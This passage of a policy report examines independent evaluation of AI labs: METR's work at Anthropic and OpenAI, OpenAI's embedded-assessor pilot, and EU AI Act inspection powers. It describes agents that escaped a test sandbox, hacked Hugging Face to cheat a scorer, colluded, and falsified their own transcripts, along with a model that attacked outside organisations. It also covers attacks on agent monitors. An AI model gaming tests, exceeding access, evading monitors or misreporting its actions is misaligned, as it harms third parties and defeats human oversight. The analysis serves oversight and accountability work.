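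Anthropic's reason for withholding details still deserves some weight. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy on scaling, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He granted that leaving out details would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. That risk gives people who worry about the pace of AI development a reason to hesitate before demanding that a company publish its methods for increasing it.

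Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company declined on 4 December, citing the risk that public disclosure would help other developers. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter sent in reply the same day, accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping rivals is a much weaker reason to withhold the material from a public authority that would keep it confidential than to withhold it from the public. A confidential copy could leak, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk when it gave METR access.

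### Why the redaction rights differ

In November, Anthropic used a broader right than the one it had announced in October. Between those dates, METR published a review under even broader terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR had engaged them before the October announcement, that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and that they expected different terms in future.

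| Arrangement | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Research acceleration report, published 5 November | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | No veto; require redactions in predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls within them |

The most likely explanation is that the November report came under an earlier agreement, since METR's access for it began on 12 August, two months before the new terms. It would be wrong to read the report as a breach of the October promise.

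It's less clear that the October terms would have changed the result. Anthropic lists computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and the November report drew on training metrics and scores for unreleased models. Much of that data would presumably count as commercially sensitive, especially since Anthropic decides what counts.

The wording of Anthropic's rights also didn't predict how much it removed. It could have vetoed the misalignment review outright, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic removed far more from the November report, where its right was narrower. The most obvious difference between the two cases is what METR had seen. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but a company won't want much of that evidence published.

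### Documents and staff, with little access to model internals

METR's in-depth November assessment involved no interpretability. METR relied on documents and conversations with staff. It couldn't run the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to. It had no probes, activations or weights to work with. This is usually called outside-the-box access, and METR lacked even black-box access to the newest models. On the scale proposed by Charnock and colleagues, the assessment would fall below the lowest level for model access, although its eleven weeks far exceeded the 20 business days they ask for.

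This suited the question, because training records and internal release dates bear directly on whether a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, while activations could reveal little about it. But the report is not evidence that METR can now check what goes on inside Anthropic's models.

METR has done more hands-on work at Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This work tested the safeguards around the models and didn't require explaining the models' computation.

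The October terms could expand METR's access. If Anthropic's risk teams can use the probes that the company applied to Mythos 5.2, a METR team with similar access should be able to use them too. That would give METR the equal access that Apollo Research had asked for. Rerunning Anthropic's analysis of the model's awareness of being tested would be a good early check of what "employee-like" access means in practice.

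### Who pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the most obvious part of this standard because it refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations. However, it acknowledges that companies have given it free model access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

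Gyges thinks this fails any serious test of independence. The tokens are worth a lot of money, METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at the companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Gyges traces $10 million of its recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands.

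The social ties are the most worrying part, because a rule about payment doesn't reduce them. METR's published work is some evidence against this worry. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the evidence in the company's report didn't adequately support it. In November it disputed the company's account of its own threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either finding. In both cases, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, as it had in a review of sabotage risk in October 2025. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use.

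Anthropic's other large arrangement, which does involve payment, is a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, announced on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

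Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, which will pay for the work and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI being seen as safe.

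A company can pay for its own evaluation without ruining it. The main US regulator of national banks is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises. But a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding, and Anthropic's evaluators lack that protection. A pooled fund would provide some, as long as no single company could cut off an evaluator.

### Good access to weak evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the new access produces useful results. The US think tank is concerned that even a well-funded and independent evaluator may learn little.

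Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, gave several practical reasons for doubt on the day Anthropic announced its terms. Evaluators need expertise in the system they assess, and their methods vary so much that their results are hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A researcher may need the model's weights to repeat someone else's test. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, so it had a stake in the scheme.

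In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection to the terms "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it. AI companies rarely make definite claims about risk, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment.

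METR had access to non-public material for its May review, but that access couldn't fix the flaws in a central piece of Anthropic's evidence, a survey of how the company's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer-grained answers, and report other measures that might give earlier warning.

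## OpenAI: the breach investigation and the embedded assessors

METR was working inside OpenAI months before Anthropic announced its October arrangement, because of an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

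OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigate what the agents had done. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, for longer assessments of its models and safeguards.

### Six days and three visits

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because they had told the company what was missing. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

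| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Record of the message board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A partial reconstruction, then the full 1.2 million entries late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Full | A much better picture, with most of the attack still missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Full | A nearly complete chronology |

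(The entries outnumber the messages because agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them.)

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much this missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied every transcript from the period that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. With these, the investigators traced 93 messages out of 100 to the exact action that wrote them and probably identified which agents wrote six more.

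Other investigators could use the same check if they have two records, neither compiled from the other, like the messages and transcripts here. The check quantifies how much is missing. Without it, METR would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the selection was representative.

The third visit also changed the findings, because only then did the investigators learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have treated the transcripts as accurate. METR found falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it saw were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

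### One of the suspects did the reading

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model had run all or nearly all of the rest.

METR acknowledges that the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch any analysis agent lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

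The investigators spot-checked the AI's work, and METR says they could not have covered the data in the time without AI help. But the choice of model was a weakness that a future investigation could avoid. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's machines, would have kept the transcripts inside the company without relying on a model involved in the events to describe its own side's conduct. The open model might have been less capable, so it would probably be best to use both and look closely wherever they disagreed.

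### Seven questions, and those left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the work began. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. METR concluded that it had, because many of the test's tasks could not be solved in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

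The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI had responded well. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to a training run that contributed to the main model. During that run, agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed the systems around them, and training reinforced the probing. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. This account is plausible, and admitting it goes against the company's interest,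 but METR did not check it and had not seen OpenAI's report when the two organisations published on the same day.

OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. An independent account of how OpenAI missed that warning would be at least as useful to other companies as the account of what the agents did.

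OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's text except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. In its opening statement, METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

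A footnote in the report is more troubling than the redactions. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who works by invitation will feel the same pressure, though most would not have disclosed it.

### What METR had proposed the day before

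METR published a general proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely. In May, METR had already documented 44 such incidents across four companies, so it was asking for these steps to become routine.

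An investigation would first establish what happened: the models and safeguards involved, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and how much further they might have gone. It would then look for the cause in training, and ask whether the company's planned remedy would deal with it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits that description of a first stage:

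| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
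| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

Nobody has announced the second stage. METR's later assessment under the November pilot is the closest to it, but covers a different subject, OpenAI's largest training run.

### The case for keeping the model

The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either. The company moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys.

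As far as the public accounts show, nobody examined the model's internals. OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's technical report. He objects that the investigators had to rely on the agents' own written account, which the agents had been trying to falsify.

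The written account was still very informative. The agents discussed at length their plans to cheat, and OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Henry concedes that interpretability tools are young, and he cites Google DeepMind researchers who found that most of these tools struggle with large models doing long tasks. A feature dictionary might have added little to what the agents had already written.

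The better reason to keep such a model is that investigators can run it again under different conditions, while transcripts record only what happened. These agents believed, wrongly, that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and that belief seems to have motivated most of the tampering. Investigators could tell a new set of agents that nobody will read their transcripts and see whether the tampering stops. They could also give another set only solvable tasks. Such experiments would provide evidence about how far the agents might have gone in other circumstances, a question METR's investigation had to leave aside.

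If the weights are kept, researchers can recompute most of the activations by running an old transcript through the model, so nobody needed to record them in July. If a better probe for deception appears in 2028, someone could apply it to these agents at the moment they decided to join the attack, except where parts of the transcript are missing or false. Earlier checkpoints would help show when in training the behaviour began.

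However, the model has shown that it can break into well-defended systems, so every surviving copy is worth stealing, and running it again risks repeating the accident. OpenAI addressed both dangers by keeping the model intact but out of use. This was a sensible first step in July, but it does not settle who may open the model again, in what kind of isolation, or how long OpenAI must keep it. Without a rule on how long, the company could delete the main piece of evidence whenever storing it became inconvenient.

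The other records need protection too. The security team's repairs in early July cleared an earlier message board as a side effect. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them edit it. METR thinks material changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. Companies could automatically copy such records and store them where agents have no access, before anyone knows whether an incident has occurred.

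### Four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it calls the first phase of embedded assessments. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
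| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
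| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, on OpenAI's monitoring. This would build on work METR reported in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

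Under the pilot, METR can sample from the models it is investigating, which it could not do in August. This also makes its task the most open-ended of the four, since the other assessors work from questions or tests that are largely fixed in advance.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if models reasoned about it, someone could detect the reasoning. Cotra had complained that AI companies rarely make definite claims about risk. These are an improvement because each could turn out to be false, but they still need careful definition. For example, July's agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure during a test, which counts against the third claim only if a test counts as internal use.

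The claims belong to a method that OpenAI set out in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wants to collect specific, testable claims into a "safety case", an argument that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Outside assessors would then check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. OpenAI also asks that companies get time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

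### The interpretability team reports inward

Goodfire has the most direct access to model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but it will also publish some of them.

This arrangement makes sense for repairing models. An engineer who wants to know why a training run went wrong needs a fully detailed answer that week, which a public report could not provide. But it also makes the interpretability part of the pilot a service to the company. If a Goodfire researcher found signs that a model was concealing something, the people who trained the model would learn of it first, and the public might learn of it only in general terms.

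Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown some independence by refusing, but it has also learned how much its client values it.

Apollo could make good use of Goodfire's readings. Its fourth claim, that someone could detect the reasoning behind subversion, is partly about whether a model's written reasoning leaves out things its activations contain. In May, Apollo asked that evaluators routinely get access to activations. OpenAI says Apollo's access includes models, checkpoints and tools for independent testing, but it is unclear from this whether Apollo can read activations itself. If it can't, a formal way to request analyses from Goodfire would be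 an easy substitute.

The assessors' payment terms also differ. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. METR generally refuses payment. Mowshowitz gives no payment terms for Apollo or Goodfire. OpenAI said in 2025 that it generally offers compensation to every outside assessor and lets each decide whether to accept.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

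Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it. If the records don't show whether this happened, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo may then tell readers that it did and explain how this limits the conclusions.

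The rule has a fair purpose. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak about work they only half know, so an assessor should check a remark before publishing it. An attestation is also worth more than a remark because the company has vouched for it. But the rule lets OpenAI decide which uncheckable statements can be published, and the most valuable testimony is often about things nobody wrote down, such as a warning that a manager dismissed. The right to report a refusal helps only if Apollo can indicate what the refusal was about, since readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement".

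### Results about models the public never sees

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two limits on what Transluce can publish. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about such models.

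The second limit is more serious. The model behind the July attack was internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor, it could not publish anything about them, even in outline. The terms of the August investigation were looser, and METR published dozens of pages, with redactions, on an unreleased model's conduct. OpenAI may fear that results about an internal model would reveal its capabilities to competitors. Redaction could remove those details and leave the safety findings, as it largely did in August.

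Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the best feature of the agreement because the Committee, though it lacks a bank regulator's powers, is closer to having power over the company than any outside reader. Transluce can also go directly to the Committee if OpenAI's executives fail to resolve a dispute about access or redactions. But the Committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and outsiders won't know how it responds to findings they can't read.

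Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to let Transluce test a certain checkpoint, for example, readers will know that the evidence doesn't cover it. Publishing refusals also gives a company a reason to refuse less often.

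Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions outside evaluators should have. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but six weeks with selected tests could still be enough under AEF-1 if Transluce draws conclusions only about those tests. If all four assessors used the standard, readers could compare their conditions item by item instead of gathering the details from announcements and posts.

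### The contracts a year earlier

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and the contracts cover shorter assessments before a model's release, so the comparison is not exact.

Under those contracts, testers could use their results for non-commercial research but needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. They could not disclose confidential information, which included unreleased models, their outputs, any findings made with them, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published reports after such reviews. Payment to testers did not depend on their results.

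The 2026 terms allow clearly more openness about the arrangement itself than the earlier contracts, under which a tester needed permission even to say that it had needed permission. Transluce has editorial control and has published its conditions, and Apollo has described its conditions in detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

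Much less has changed for unreleased models. The ban in Transluce's agreement closely resembles the old definition of confidential information. The old contracts counted a model as non-public only until its release, so a tester could wait until then and seek approval. Waiting doesn't help if OpenAI never intends to release the model. These models matter more than they did in 2025 because the worst known accident involved one.

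### The critics and OpenAI's reply

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

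OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx argued that evaluators discover their blind spots through interviews. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims.

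The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. An employee can ask a colleague a question without clearing it first, and Transluce rejects the description "employee-like". OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for less. Mowshowitz worries that the company is quietly retreating from Altman's pledge, though he credits it for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. The critics are only half right about standards, because AEF-1 exists and one of OpenAI's assessors will use it, although it wasn't written specifically for embedded work.

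The limits matter more for Apollo's task than for Transluce's. Transluce can judge a set of tests mostly from the tests and the transcripts, so access to Slack would add little. Apollo has to find out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and the first sign of that might well be a message from one engineer to another about something puzzling. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed the message boards, but the news did not reach the people who needed it. An assessor with access to internal messages might have come across it, while one who could interview only the people on a list would have needed luck to find it.

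### Three dismissals

On 9 October, five weeks before the pilot, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

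The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages and policies at issue are private. A company is entitled to discipline someone who hands over material that its agreement with an evaluator doesn't cover. But a company could also apply a vague confidentiality policy strictly to people whose disclosures were unwelcome and leniently to everyone else. Employees have to consider both possibilities when an assessor asks them a question, and may reasonably say less.

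The pilot's terms help employees on Apollo's approved list, who have good evidence that OpenAI wanted them to talk to Apollo. But an employee who is not on the list and approaches Apollo with a concern will come to OpenAI's attention before saying anything of substance, and that person is more likely than most to have something unwelcome to report. Attestation adds another risk, because a request to confirm a particular fact may reveal which employee mentioned it, especially on a small team.

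OpenAI could reduce these risks without giving the assessors any more access. It could publish what staff may discuss with an assessor, promise not to punish anyone for a good-faith answer within those limits, and let employees take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee without telling their managers, much as Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. The September open letter had asked companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, but employees who answer evaluators' questions have more to lose, since an assessor whom OpenAI sends away still has a job.

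## Inspection by law, and how access can be made secure

METR, Apollo Research and the other assessors work at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, and none can force a company to show what it wants to withhold. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to order companies to open their most capable models to inspectors, and to fine those that refuse. It has started with written questions, and lawyers already disagree about how much the power covers.

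### What the Commission can demand

The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission, the duties began in August 2025, and providers had a year to comply before enforcement started.

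The Commission's AI Office can ask a provider for documents and information. If these aren't enough to determine whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. *Article 92* allows access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model) or through other technical means, "including source code". The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests before requesting access.

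Source code alone would be of limited use, because what a language model has learned is in its weights. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) greatly expanded the list of what access may include. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Access may now include the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, which would cover both probing and steering. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Altman promised evaluators something similar in September, but OpenAI's pilot fell short of it.

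Suppose the AI Office doubted a company's claim that a model's awareness of being tested hardly affects its behaviour. It would ask for the internal test reports. If those didn't settle the question, the Commission could order the company to let its experts read activations and steer the model by a certain date. The order must specify the tools and conditions, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand the weights merely as a precaution. It could also set a minimum connection speed. A study like *AuditBench* takes hundreds of runs for each set of tools, so a slow enough interface could make it impossible even if the company refused nothing.

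Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to incomplete or misleading answers. The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

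A rich company might still decide that its secrets are worth more than that. The July regulation gives the Commission a harsher option for urgent cases. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a provider has broken the law.

### Who would carry out an inspection

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or directly from its scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June, according to its release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

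The AI Office will need the help because it is too small to inspect every important model in depth. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. However, the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have such ties, including METR and OpenAI's other assessors. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, because the Commission only has to consider these ties. But if it applies the rule strictly, it will lose much of the available experience, and if it applies the rule loosely, a company's contractor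 could inspect a rival. A reasonable compromise would be for experienced evaluators to help design the tests and for experts without such ties to draw the conclusions.

Inspectors must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn less from a compulsory inspection than it did from METR's redacted report. However, the Commission makes the final decision on what counts as secret, whereas Anthropic makes that decision under its October terms with METR. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and describe what each redaction removes. After giving the company at least a week to object, it can reject a claim, or publish the information anyway if there is an overriding interest in disclosure.

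### Evaluators whom the company chooses

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers a different group, the outside evaluators that companies bring in themselves. Companies that sign the code commit to giving these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The AL1 to AL3 scale is an attempt to define how much access is appropriate.

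Signing the Code is voluntary. When it came out, the law firm Sidley (2025) explained that signatories could use it to show compliance with the Act. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that hasn't signed still has its duties under the Act, but it has made no promise under the Code about outside evaluators.

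A signatory could offer an evaluator little more than a chat window and call that appropriate. Until August, the Commission could do little about it. Now the AI Office can ask the company to justify its choice, and the office's first formal requests included questions about external evaluation. Companies may also give their chosen evaluators more access if they would otherwise face an inspection by people they didn't choose.

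### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two accidents soon became the focus. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

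*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In October the Commission asked for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

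Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the central legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this leaves a serious gap. The Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the market, so a company might owe no duties for a model it never sells.

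If that reading is right, the Commission couldn't order access to OpenAI's unreleased research model, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A company could then avoid inspection of its most dangerous model by using it only in-house.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Some of the Act's other provisions support this. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. According to the European Commission, a company must also report a model still in development once it knows that the model will be among the most advanced. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act didn't apply to models before release. A company could answer that both duties cover only models being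 developed for the market, not pure research models.

The Commission seems to be considering a narrower argument, that the accidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would avoid the hardest part of the dispute if the models involved were already on sale, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. The Commission probably has a better case for any released model involved than for OpenAI's research model. Lawmakers could close the gap by making the duties begin with development. Illinois has partly done this, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in the US state laws it discusses still begin when a company deploys a model.

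### A right of entry in the United States

Federal testers in the United States have worked under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would change this, but none is yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would set up evaluations under a new Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

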